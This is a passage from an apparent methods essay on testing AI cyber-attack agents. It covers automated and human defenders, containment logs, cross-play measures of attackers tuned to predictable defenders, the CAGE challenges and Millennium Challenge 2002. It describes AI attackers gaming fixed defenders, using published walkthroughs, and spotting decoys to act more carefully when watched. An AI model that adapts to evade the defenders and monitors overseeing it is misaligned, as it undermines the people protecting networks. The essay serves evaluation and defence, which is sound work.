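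Pair 4 is better evidence because it came after the full clean-up. Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice there was to leave LSA protection off, which was already the default, yet containment blocks of the two main types rose from 71 in the baseline to 924 in the next test. No setting had changed, and old alerts can't explain the rise if the clean-up worked. Microsoft may have changed something, or NodeZero, which varies its route and timing, may have retried more often from a contained account. The paper can't separate these explanations, so it shows that the defence was not repeatable, but not how much of the variation came from Microsoft.

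Microsoft was changing the product at the time. In its release notes for May 2026, the month of both dated baselines, it announced a preview in which attack disruption could isolate machines from the network. Two months earlier, a feature that contains accounts before an attacker has used them became generally available. It is unknown whether either change affected the lab, but a tester who repeated a February experiment in June could have faced a defender with more ways to respond, even with identical settings.

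### Gaps in the product's own records

A tester also needs to know what the defender did, but the logs show this only in part. The rule against password theft logged 55 events, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials. The other rule the agents used, which blocks commands sent through two Windows administration tools, logged 47 events, compared with 66 such actions. Neither rule logged a block within a minute of a matching action by NodeZero.

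Read literally, this means that the rules never stopped NodeZero. That may be nearly true of the password rule, because most of its events came from ordinary Windows activity. The paper gives the share from one Windows service process as 69% in one place and 89% in another. The second rule mostly fired on processes that NodeZero had started, but the log has only one entry per process per hour, marked with the time of the first event, so the rule could have blocked many more commands than the log shows.

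NodeZero's own log provides a partial check on the defender's records. It recorded 15 actions in which the attack program reached its target but something prevented it from running. In 13 of these cases, Microsoft Defender had logged a block on the same machine within five minutes. The paper's figure of 13% of interventions missing from the defender's records comes from the other two. With only 15 cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 40%. Some of the 13 matches could also be coincidences, since several tests produced hundreds of blocks within an hour or two.

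### Four remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to clear the product's state between runs. Prinos and Brush closed old alerts and incidents, released isolated machines, reset risk scores and removed the settings the agents had applied. Someone still had to release contained user accounts by hand in Microsoft's web portal, so an automated clean-up could easily miss them. Restoring the lab's machines from a clean copy would not be enough, because part of the state is in Microsoft's cloud.

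Whether to start with a clean state depends on the claim being tested. A clean start suits a claim about an attacker's first attempt on a quiet network, but it removes the memory of earlier activity that a real defence uses. Microsoft describes an intrusion in which attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines about half an hour after they began. The software had already linked that account to the attack, so it contained the account and protected the machines the software covered. A tester should therefore never clear state in the middle of an attack. If the claim is about an attacker that returns after failing, the tester should keep the state between attempts and treat the whole series as one run.

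Testers can also record the product's version and settings. The record should include the software version, the detection data, the mode of every rule, the automation levels, the exclusions and the date. Keeping this record doesn't make the test less realistic, but the product still isn't reproducible, because a customer can't reinstall last month's version of a cloud service.

Freezing the product causes more problems. Microsoft requires the antivirus components behind the ASR rules to be no more than two versions out of date. Since it updates the engine every month, a frozen copy would fail that requirement after the third update. Prinos and Brush disabled cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft could change it during the experiment. This removed one source of variation, but it also removed protection that customers would normally have.

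It is usually better to let the product change and to design a comparison of two attackers so that the vendor's changes affect both about equally. A tester can do this by alternating between the attackers over the same few days and repeating the baseline throughout. The comparison is then fair, although the success rates apply only to the product as it was that week.

The third remedy is to switch layers off one at a time, which is the only direct way to learn what each one contributes. Testing two layers this way takes four configurations. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 80% of runs with neither layer, 60% with ASR rules alone, 30% with containment alone and 25% with both. Containment lowers success by 50 points on its own but by only 35 when the rules are also on, because the rules have already stopped some of the same attacks. Counting blocks in runs with both layers on would not reveal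 this difference.

Microsoft Defender's settings don't fully separate automatic containment from automated investigation. The "no automated response" level excludes machines from automatic containment, but Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says it also stops automated investigations. Microsoft advises against this level because it weakens security. Runs with reduced configurations can therefore help explain a result, but claims about customers who follow Microsoft's advice must be based on runs with all protections on.

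The fourth is to check the product's records against logs from the attacker's side. This reduces realism very little, provided the attacker can't read the extra log, since a precise reason for each failure would help it adapt. The check may be harder with a language model than with NodeZero, which assigns its failures to set categories. A language model may wrongly attribute an error to a defender when the network was down. The tester should save the exact commands and outputs and check the target machines, instead of relying on the model's explanation. Microsoft directs customers to a separate log, the Action Center, for the containment decisions.

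### Testing detection and protection separately

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, tests commercial security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations. The tests imitate known attacker groups and, as Prinos and Brush note, score a product's detection separately from its protection. A single run can't measure both well. If the product blocks the third step of an attack, the later steps may never happen, so the run doesn't show whether the product would have detected them. The nearly empty NodeZero tests are an extreme case of this.

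Prinos and Brush measured detection and prevention in the same runs. Their first and last tests in each experiment show detection for 86% to 100% of events and prevention for 0% to 15%. The attacker, NodeZero, took about 120 actions per test on average, while the combined records for a test hold between 560 and 4,260 events. Most of those events must therefore come from the defender's side, where a detection is almost guaranteed, so the detection figure does not measure the share of attacker actions that the product noticed.

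A tester of AI attackers could borrow MITRE's separation by doing two sets of runs. In the first, the ASR rules would be in audit mode and automatic response would be off, so the attacker could continue and the log would show when each alert occurred. In the second, everything would be on. The alert times from the first set alone can't predict the results of the second, because this product doesn't contain an attacker after every alert. Prinos and Brush cite an analysis of MITRE results from 37 vendors, in which Shen and colleagues concluded that alerts about single steps don't provide enough confidence for an automatic response.

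MITRE's published scores are an imperfect guide to how products perform on real networks, because vendors can change their products' settings to improve their scores and the public results don't disclose the specific changes. A customer who buys the same product may therefore get a defender configured differently from the one MITRE tested.

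## How AI attackers adapt to a predictable defender

Developers can tune an AI attacker to a test, just as vendors can tune their products. This is easier when the defender always responds the same way. The attacker may then score higher without getting any better against other defenders.

### Best response and exploitability

Suppose two routes lead to a protected server and the defender can watch only one. An attacker that always takes route 2 will succeed 100% of the time against a script that always watches route 1 and 0% of the time against a script that always watches route 2, even though its skill is the same in both tests.

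Taking route 2 is the best response to the first script, meaning the strategy that does best against that particular defender. Let U(α, π) be the success rate of attacker α against defender policy π. The exploitability of π is the most an attacker can gain by switching from its usual strategy, α₀, to a best response:

E(π) = max U(α, π) − U(α₀, π),

where the maximum is over all possible attackers α. An attacker that picks a route at random beats the first script half the time, so if that is the usual strategy, the script's exploitability is 0.5.

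Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, give a two-sided definition of exploitability. For a pair of strategies, it is the larger of the gains that the attacker and the defender could each make by switching while the other's strategy stays fixed. A pair with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, this happens when both sides choose a route at random with equal odds. The attacker then wins half the time whatever it does, so tuning it to the defender doesn't raise its win rate.

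Nobody can try every strategy on a realistic cyber range. Testers can only tune an attacker as far as their budget allows and measure how much it gains, so the result is a lower bound on the defender's true exploitability.

### How knowledge of the defender reaches the attacker

An attacker can adapt to a defender in at least five ways, and each calls for a different precaution.

| Route | Where the knowledge is stored | What a tester can do |
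|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the range | The model's weights | Ask the developer what the model trained on |
| Developers tuning prompts and tools | The software around the model | Freeze the software before its developers see the defender |
| Memory kept between runs | Notes and logs | Delete them before each run |
| Published solutions | Training data, or web pages the agent finds during the run | Keep the defender's rules private and restrict web access |
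| Inference within one long run | The model's working context | Vary the defender, and record what it revealed and when |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives a reward for what works. The model can learn to exploit a fixed defender without anyone intending it to, because the reward favours whatever beats that defender on the range.

Developers can tune an attacker simply by trying several set-ups and keeping the best. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three ways of organising their attacking agents in early sessions, then chose the team set-up for their later tests with defenders on CYBER RANGES. This is normal engineering, but it would inflate the score if the same defender were used for both the selection and the final test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that attackers could improve an agent's capability by over 40%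 within a fixed compute budget, though that figure covers capability in general, not adaptation to a defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agents sometimes looked up published walkthroughs. An automated defender's code, if released, also works as a published solution, because anyone can practise against an exact copy for as long as they like.

An attacker that works out over several hours of a run how the defender responds has shown a useful skill, since a real intruder can do the same. But if it knew this before the run began, it may have shown only that its developers had access to the range.

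### Language-model attackers trained against a defender

The most direct evidence comes from *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to attack automated defenders in two simulators. The model reads a summary of logs from past runs and writes a strategy, which a second model turns into a program. The program attacks the defender, and the result becomes the reward for training the first model. The defender's policy stays fixed throughout.

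Masukawa and colleagues report that their attacker made the scores of four defenders an average of 628% worse than the simulator's standard scripted attacker did. Scores in this simulator are penalties, so the penalties were about seven times as large as those under the scripted attacker. In the other simulator, the defender lost over 99% of its reward. The small trained model also did more damage than much larger models, which suggests that practice mattered more than size.

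However, much of this damage may have little to do with the particular defenders. For *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote a harsher attacker by hand for the same simulator, using Trident's format but no language model or automated search. They changed the standard attacker's odds of choosing each action and its priorities among machines, so that it spent more time on the actions that lost the defender points. Penalties rose from 187 to 1,116 for one public defender, KEEP, and from 136 to 843 for another, H-MARL Expert. The same attacker caused both increases, each about sixfold, without being trained against either defender. Trident's sevenfold average therefore can't separate what its model learned about the defenders from what it learned about causing damage in this simulator.

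*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes another system, in which a fixed language model sets the strategy every 20 steps and a trained controller picks each action. The controller faces a single H-MARL defender, so the experiment can show that the attacker has improved, but not whether the improvement would help against other defenders.

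There is little direct evidence on language-model attackers. It comes from simulators in which attackers choose from a short list of abstract actions, and it is mostly about how much an attacker gains against a defender it knows. Games provide better evidence of how much an attacker loses against an unfamiliar defender.

### Unfamiliar partners and superhuman Go programs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of AI agents together in simple two-player games. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. In one game, laser tag, a player scores by hitting the other with a light beam. On three laser tag maps, the new pairs scored 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% less than the original pairs, even though all the agents had learned the same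 game by the same method.

The loss was only 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one about reaching a destination. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it matters little who the other player is in these games because they require no coordination. By the same logic, an AI attacker's performance should drop little against a new defender if it depends mainly on weaknesses in the network, and a lot if it depends on how the defender reacts.

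The laser tag figures add both players' points together, so they don't translate directly into attack success rates. They show that the agents' play depended on a familiar partner, but not how much worse an attacker would do against a new defender.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, known as adversarial policies, specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Their win rate against KataGo therefore badly overstates how well they play Go.

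But the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it. It still worked after an attempt to train KataGo against it. A trick learned from one opponent can therefore work on many others that share its weakness, so success against several defenders may not prove general skill.

### The same fault with the roles reversed

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges are public competitions to build automated defenders that adapt to scripted attackers. The challenges run on CybORG, an open-source simulator that researchers have also used for experiments with human participants.

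The second challenge, CAGE 2, simulates a factory's network and has only two attacking scripts. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest path to the most important server, while Meander explores one part of the network at a time. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender recognises that there is no threat.

In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) found that hierarchical defenders generally did best among the competitors' entries. Such a defender has several specialists, each trained against a different attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and picks the matching specialist. If entries are ranked by the sum of their average scores against B-line and Meander over the three run lengths, hierarchical defenders take four of the top five places. The runner-up instead took a vote among several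 networks, which shows that a defender could do well without identifying the attacker.

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a selector in detail. The selector decides once per run, on the fourth step, which script it faces. One version uses a single rule, which identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in the first four steps. Foley and colleagues wrote this rule after studying the scripts in a controlled copy of the simulator. They say they chose the hierarchical design to exploit the fact that there were two adversaries.

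This is a sensible way to win the competition, but the score then partly measures how well a defender can tell two known programs apart. Kiely and colleagues note that a defender trained against only one attacker does poorly against others. A single network trained against all of them gives broader protection, but does less well against each attacker than a specialist would.

An attacker that switches strategy partway through a run would test the selector's weakness. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, a script by Potteiger and colleagues that starts as Meander and becomes B-line after a random number of steps. A defender that chooses a specialist only once, on step four, would probably pick the one for Meander and keep it after the switch.

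Bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator probably also influenced the defenders' strategies. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that some defensive actions did not work as intended and that the defender could not see some of the attacker's exploits. An AI attacker can likewise come to depend on a fault in the range, such as the router configuration in Zero Energy.

### The cross-play test

A tester can measure how much an attacker depends on a familiar defender by borrowing Lanctot and colleagues' method. The tester chooses defenders A, B and C and tunes a separate copy of the attacker against each, using the same budget for each copy. Every tuned attacker then faces every defender. The table gives invented success rates for the tuned attackers and an untuned one.

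| Attacker | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned against A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Tuned against B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Tuned against C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Untuned | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The diagonal, where each tuned attacker meets the defender it knows, has a mean of D = 0.80. The other six pairings of tuned attackers have a mean of O = 0.45. The cross-play loss is

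(D − O) / D = (0.80 − 0.45) / 0.80 ≈ 0.44,

so the attackers lose 44% of their success when the defender is unfamiliar. Because each defender appears once on the diagonal and twice off it, a defender that is easier for everyone doesn't distort the comparison.

Interpreting the cross-play loss of 0.44 requires the untuned attacker's mean success rate, which is 0.40. Tuning added 0.40 to that rate against the familiar defender but only 0.05 against the others, so an eighth of the improvement carried over. If the untuned attacker's rate had been 0.20, the loss would still be 0.44, but about 42% of the improvement would have carried over. The same loss can therefore occur whether tuning taught the attacker almost nothing general or a good deal.

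The loss can also miss adaptation. If all three defenders share a weakness, as the Go programs did, an attacker that relies on it does well in every pairing and the loss is close to zero. The loss is also close to zero if the attacker relies on a fault in the range, because all the pairings run on the same range. Detecting reliance on such a fault requires a second range with a different network.

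Chance also makes the estimate imprecise. With ten runs per pairing, the 95% interval for the loss in the example is roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Those 90 runs would cost about $15,000, excluding tuning, at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Tuning results vary with the random seed. When Rice and colleagues trained a KEEP defender with the same recipe from three random seeds, the average scores differed by as much as 127 points, more than half of the original defender's total penalty of about 191. Attackers may vary just as much, so a tester should tune several against each defender. Otherwise, one lucky tuning run on the diagonal could be mistaken for adaptation.

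The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of defenders, so a test with ten defenders has 100 pairings. Lanier and colleagues had the same problem when searching for equilibria. They simulated the pairings that could affect the equilibrium and predicted the rest with a learned model, which they deliberately allowed to be inaccurate. That shortcut suits their purpose but not this test, because the cross-play loss weights all off-diagonal pairings equally. A tester short of money would do better to run all the diagonal pairings and a random sample of the others.

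### Making the defender harder to learn

The simplest remedy is the fixed list of random delays described earlier. It prevents an attacker from predicting the exact minute of containment, but the trigger, action and scope stay the same, and the attacker can still learn the usual range of delays. A developer who sees the list can tune a model to it, so the tester should keep it secret until the last model has run.

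Testers can vary more of the defence by writing many scripts with different triggers, actions and scopes and drawing one for each run. Results from laser tag are encouraging for this approach. Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents against mixtures of other agents' strategies, built up over ten levels. On the three maps, the loss in score with unfamiliar partners fell from 34.2% to 5.5%, from 62.5% to 8.2% and from 71.7% to 15.0%. Scores with familiar partners fell slightly on two maps and rose on the third.

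More variety had diminishing returns. On the map with the largest original loss, three levels of training reduced the loss to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%. A level is not a script, so testers can't use these numbers to decide how many scripts to write, but CAGE 2 shows that two can be too few. An attacker that can identify the script early in a run could switch to a prepared response. Scripts that differ by degrees, or that change partway through a run as RedSwitch does, would make this harder.

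Developers can still tune their attackers against a family of scripts, but the tuning rewards tricks that work against many of them, because a trick that beats only one script in twenty adds little to the average score.

A held-out defender is one that neither the attacker nor its developers have encountered before the test. It gives the most direct evidence of how an attacker performs against an unfamiliar defence, but the tester has to allow for differences in difficulty. Suppose a tuned attacker beats the public defender in 80% of runs and the held-out one in 50%, while an untuned attacker beats them in 40% and 30%. The untuned attacker's 10-point drop reflects the held-out defender's greater difficulty, so only the other 20 points of the tuned attacker's 30-point drop are evidence that it had adapted to the public defender.

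A held-out defender becomes less secret with each use, because every score a developer receives gives some information about it. A developer who tries ten versions of a model and keeps the best has begun to tune against that defender. The run logs contain much more information, and if the model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer may have a record of everything the defender did. A tester should therefore limit the number of attempts and agree beforehand on who may read the logs. The held-out defender also has to differ in substance from the public ones, because a copy with new delays would share most of their weaknesses.

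Retiring a script after use deals with this leakage, but old and new results are then no longer directly comparable. If one model wins 40% of runs against last year's script and its successor wins 60% against this year's, the new script may just be easier. The tester can make the results comparable by running the older model against both scripts before retiring the old one. The tester can then publish the old script so that other laboratories can check the earlier results.

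### Real defenders are predictable too

One objection is that these precautions make the test less realistic. Many companies use the same security products with similar settings, and their staff follow written playbooks. A real attacker can buy a popular product and practise against it. An AI attacker that has learned how the product behaves could therefore use that knowledge against real companies, and a test that treats all such knowledge as cheating would understate the risk.

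The objection holds for knowledge that applies to many real organisations. The Go results show how widely such knowledge can apply and how hard it can be to remove the weakness behind it. But an attacker may also have learned that a script always waits exactly 30 minutes, which won't help against a company that has never used the script. Schlette and colleagues found that even shared playbooks vary between organisations.

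Testers can separate learning that carries over to real defenders from learning that only works against the test defender by choosing held-out defenders that resemble the real defenders the claim is about. For a claim about companies that use a particular EDR product, the held-out defenders should all use that product, but with the settings and playbooks of different companies. The attacker then still benefits from what it has learned about the product, as it would against those companies, but not from what it has learned about one tester's configuration. For a claim about organisations in general, the held-out defenders should also use different products.

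The amount of practice an AI attacker gets before a test should also match the claim the test is meant to support. Trident's training data include 9,500 recorded runs from the CAGE 4 simulator. An intruder could perhaps rehearse that often against a product in its own laboratory, but hardly against one company's SOC without anybody noticing. A score after long practice against an exact copy of the defender applies to a very well-informed attacker, such as one with inside knowledge. For an attacker meeting a company's defences for the first time, the relevant score is against defenders it has not practised on, however much it has practised elsewhere.

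## Free play by human defenders

In free play, human defenders may take any action their real role would allow, in any order. They are harder to rehearse against than a script or a commercial product, because they may respond differently the next time and they too learn from each match.

A live cyber exercise is not necessarily free play. *Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014), a MITRE guide, divides exercises into three forms. In a table-top exercise, the planners hand out written notices of imaginary events and the players discuss their responses. A hybrid exercise adds some real activity by a red team, such as network scans and fake emails. In a full live exercise, the red team carries out real attacks, but the planners still work from a list of scripted events, with the time of each event and the reaction they expect from the defenders. Another MITRE guide adds a fourth form, a full live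 exercise with no notice and only real events.

These forms describe how the attack reaches the defenders but not how freely the defenders may respond, so a tester who reports a "live exercise" still has to say what the defenders were allowed to do.

Kick also advises the controllers, who run the exercise, to have a "paper card" ready in case the red team fails. The card announces an incident so that the defenders can still practise their response. This makes sense in training, but in a test of an AI attacker it would invalidate the result, because an attacker that never got in would be treated as if it had.

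### Millennium Challenge 2002

The classic dispute over free play concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment with 13,500 personnel. It tested new ways of fighting, using both computer simulation and live manoeuvres. A US force, Blue, faced a regional enemy, Red, led by Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified US documents, Red attacked from commercial ships, used other unconventional tactics, and defeated a simulated naval battle group in ten minutes.

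In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper wrote that a naval expert then reviewed the simulation and judged that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. By his account, the controllers recorded four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and reached that count by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

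The controllers also barred Red from starting any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because too few people were available to run Blue's side of the simulation at night. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave guidance to Red's forces himself. The controllers later scripted the surrender of Red's troops on two islands and, when Blue could not find Red's commander, scripted his location too.

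General W.F. Kernan, whose command ran the experiment, defended it at a press briefing in September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). He said the opposing force was "freethinking" but "not unconstrained", because time, troops and equipment were limited. Controllers can restart a simulated unit quickly, but live forces were available only for a short period before the services needed them for real operations. Kernan didn't claim that everything had worked, and he held back two of the four main concepts for more development.

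Even so, the final report of U.S. Joint Forces Command called the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's review also acknowledged constraining free play so that Blue would win. The defence website War on the Rocks recounts that Van Riper had complained about an earlier exercise and was promised that this one would be "free play and honest".

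Kernan's reasons justify continuing the exercise after Blue's defeat, but not treating the later events as evidence that Blue's methods would beat a thinking enemy. Restoring the sunk ships allowed the live landings to go ahead, but Blue could not have restored them in a real war.

The same problem can arise in a test of an AI attacker. Suppose the defenders lock the agent out in the first hour of a three-day exercise. The organisers will probably want to let it back in, since they have paid for the range and the staff. They can do this honestly if they record the lockout as the outcome of the full attack and use the remaining days only to support claims about an attacker that already has access.

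Van Riper's report is also a useful model for recording such decisions. It lists each limit on Red, often with the controllers' reason, and rates how much it affected the assessment. Van Riper rated the biased simulation of news media as minor, the night-time rule as significant and the accumulated scripting as very significant. He calls these ratings subjective, and he was a party to the dispute, but readers can still see which conclusions each limit affects.

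### What people do that scripts do not

Human defenders in free play can affect an attacker in ways that are hard to script. The effects described here are inferred from how intrusions work, not measured.

Human defenders form hypotheses about the intruder, whereas a simple script treats an odd login on one server and a new program on another as two events. An analyst may suspect that a single intruder caused both and is heading for the payroll system, and check the machines in between. If the analyst is right, the team can cut off the attacker before it raises another alert, but a wrong guess leaves the team searching the wrong part of the network while the attack continues elsewhere. An AI attacker could make this mistake more likely, because several agents working in parallel may look like several unrelated intruders.

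Defenders can also hunt, which means searching for an intruder without an alert. A hunt can catch an attacker that avoids every detection rule, so a range without hunters makes stealth look more valuable than it is. However, if a hunt finds nothing, the team may conclude that the network is clean and dismiss the next weak sign of an intruder.

A team that finds an attacker may watch it before acting, to learn which accounts and machines it controls and remove it from all of them at once. Isolating one machine first would warn the attacker. But the attacker keeps working while the team watches. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so a team that watched a similar attack overnight could lose the whole network.

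Defenders can also plant decoys, such as a fake administrator password that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. An AI agent that tries every credential it finds would give itself away, but one that recognises the decoy learns that somebody may be watching and can become more careful. Van Riper's most effective decoy was Red's real chemical weapons. The exercise director had forbidden him to use them, but he repeatedly made them bait to draw Blue into fights with well-placed Red forces.

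Van Riper also planned around Blue's ability to intercept communications. The staff who modelled Red's communications assumed that, once Blue had destroyed the main network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could tap. Van Riper had arranged to use couriers instead. A SOC that suspects an intruder of reading its email can similarly switch to telephone calls. The attacker can then no longer read the team's plans, but the team may work more slowly, which gives the attacker more time.

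Sometimes a team delays containment to keep a service running. A hospital might leave an infected records server online until the evening, which gives the attacker several more hours. The team could use those hours to block the server's outgoing traffic and prepare a clean replacement, so that the attacker can do little with its access. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes a UK military exercise that gave defenders a reason to keep services running by scoring each team on system availability, along with detection, reporting and restoration.

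People also misread evidence. Kick describes participants who rely on a tool's output without understanding the data, and organisations that don't know what normal activity on their own network looks like. Such mistakes usually help the attacker, but not always. A team that mistakes a harmless maintenance job for an intrusion might reset every administrator password and lock out a real intruder it had never noticed.

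Human defenders work in shifts. A suspicion can be lost at a handover if nobody wrote it down, but a fresh analyst may question a conclusion that the previous shift had accepted. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy would span at least five changes between eight-hour shifts. A test that runs only in office hours removes both the handovers and the attacker's advantage of being able to work all night.

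### AI attackers that have met human defenders

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran AI attackers on a large university's computer science network, which had real staff and users and about 8,000 machines. Their system, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that starts other agents and gives them tasks. It competed with ten security professionals and several existing AI agents to find vulnerabilities. One version of ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities in ten hours and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

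The university's defences included intrusion detection and EDR software on its riskier systems. But the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. To prevent accidents, one of the researchers watched each AI agent throughout and could end the session, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test lacked authentic defensive conditions.

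In one respect, the staff made the network easier to attack than it would have been without them, because they overrode blocks in the attackers' favour. The professionals and the AI agents were still competing to find vulnerabilities in the same environment, so the ranking is evidence of that skill, but not of which of them a working IT team would have caught first.

A future study could log every approval of this kind. The first approval in a run marks when the defences would first have stopped the attacker, so the run up to that point is good evidence of how far the attacker gets before being blocked.

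Exercises with people on both sides usually give defenders more freedom, but they make it harder to isolate what the AI contributed. In April 2026, 16 teams took part in Locked Shields, the annual defence exercise of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. They defended a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks in two days, according to am.ee's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026). People on both sides used AI tools, the attackers to find weaknesses and the defenders to spot unusual activity.

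*Cybersecurity teams defend against 8,000 simulated attacks within NATO Locked Shields 2026* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that the teams also had to deal with legal questions and public communication. This resembles a real crisis more closely than a range where only technicians take part. The pace is less realistic for most organisations. If the attacks were spread evenly, each team faced about 500, or one every six minutes around the clock. A team attacked that often doesn't have to work out whether anyone is attacking, which is often the hardest question for a SOC on a quiet night.

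At the Russian cyber exercise Standoff, AI agents partnered with human hackers. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that the defenders spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks and how dangerous the new opponent was. This suggests that identifying an AI-assisted attacker can take people a long time, although a team can isolate a machine without knowing who the intruder is.

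In November 2026, the NATO centre brought AI agents and OpenAI's cyber programme Daybreak into training for offensive operations at another of its exercises, Crossed Swords (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The exercise had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*). Its purpose is to train red teams (Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, *Crossed Swords*), so the organisers have a reason to keep an attack going after a setback, much as Kernan did.

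None of these events provides a success rate for an AI system attacking alone against people who are free to stop it. An exercise as large as Locked Shields could produce one if the organisers assigned some defending teams an AI attacker with no human help and others a human red team. They would need to do this at random so that the strongest defenders didn't all face the same kind of opponent.

### One path through a large tree

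A match follows one of very many possible sequences of decisions, and a defender's early choice can affect the outcome more than any difference between two AI models.

Suppose an analyst notices an odd login in the first hour. The attacker wins 20% of the time if the analyst investigates it and 80% of the time if the analyst dismisses it. The two choices are equally likely, so the attacker wins half its matches. Two identical models that play one match each will get different results half the time, and a careless reader could conclude that the winner was the better attacker.

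Playing more matches helps mainly if more teams take part. Suppose half of all teams always investigate odd logins and the other half never do, and a model succeeds in 20% of matches against the first kind of team and 80% against the second. If one model plays only against a team that investigates and an identical model plays only against a team that doesn't, further matches between the same opponents will only make the false difference between the models look more certain.

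Statisticians describe this problem with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. If k teams each play m matches, their results carry about as much information about the average success rate as

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent matches. In the example, the variance between teams is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so ρ = 0.36. Four teams that play five matches each produce 20 results, but these are worth only about eight independent matches. Twenty teams that play once each would provide the full 20.

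A tester can also have every team face both models, which removes most of the effect of team differences from the comparison. Because teams improve with practice, half should face one model first and half should start with the other, so that the order doesn't favor either model.

Free play takes a lot of people's time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, so three analysts on duty throughout would work about 46 hours in total. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for professional penetration testers, their pay would be about $2,800, compared with $168 for the model. A test with 20 teams would cost about $55,000 in analysts' pay, not counting any training or second match.

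A single match can still be valuable. If an AI attacker reaches its goal against a competent, well-equipped team, the match proves that this can happen, which no number of undefended runs could do. However, one match is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

### What a second tester can repeat

Another tester can reproduce most of the conditions in which the defenders made their decisions, but not the decisions themselves. The starting state is the easiest condition to copy. It includes the machines and their vulnerabilities, any old alerts, ordinary user activity, and how long the defenders have already spent on the network.

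Every team should get the same written briefing. Testers should decide whether to tell the defenders that an attack is coming, when it will start, and whether the attacker is an AI system. A team that expects an AI attacker at a known time will probably monitor its systems more closely than an ordinary shift would. MITRE's no-notice format avoids this problem only if the people who know about the test keep it secret.

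Answering defenders' questions during the match can reveal what the briefing withheld. Kick says that when someone reports suspicious activity, the red team should be able to confirm or deny responsibility to the controllers within 30 minutes, so that nobody mistakes a real attack for part of the exercise. If the controllers pass on every answer, the defenders learn which of their suspicions are correct. Controllers can usually withhold the answer on an isolated range, but on a live network they may have to tell the defenders, and should then log what they said and when.

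The teams' tools, permissions and time to learn the tools also need to match. Two teams with the same EDR product are poorly matched if one can isolate a server immediately and the other has to call a manager first. A tester can further reduce the differences between teams by restricting their choices, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

Good logging can help explain why two matches went differently, though it doesn't make a match repeatable. Kick recommends a debrief straight after the exercise to compare the red team's actions with the defenders' actual and expected responses. A debrief alone is not enough, because defenders who have just learned what the attacker did may misremember what they believed at the time. It is better to have them write a short note at each important decision, recording the time, what they think is happening and which options they rejected. Writing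 notes distracts somewhat from the defence, so every team should keep them in the same way.

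## Limits placed on human defenders to make runs comparable

In bounded free play, people decide how to defend the network, but with limits on their tools, authority, information or time. Each limit makes matches easier to compare by removing one way defenders can differ, but it also removes something real defenders do.

A fixed action menu is a list of moves the defender must choose from. Without a menu, one analyst might isolate a laptop while another phones its owner, and the tester would struggle to compare the two decisions. The menu puts every decision into a known category, but defenders can't do anything the menu's author didn't think of, such as planting a fake password. It can also make defenders look better than they are, because it lists moves they might otherwise forget under pressure.

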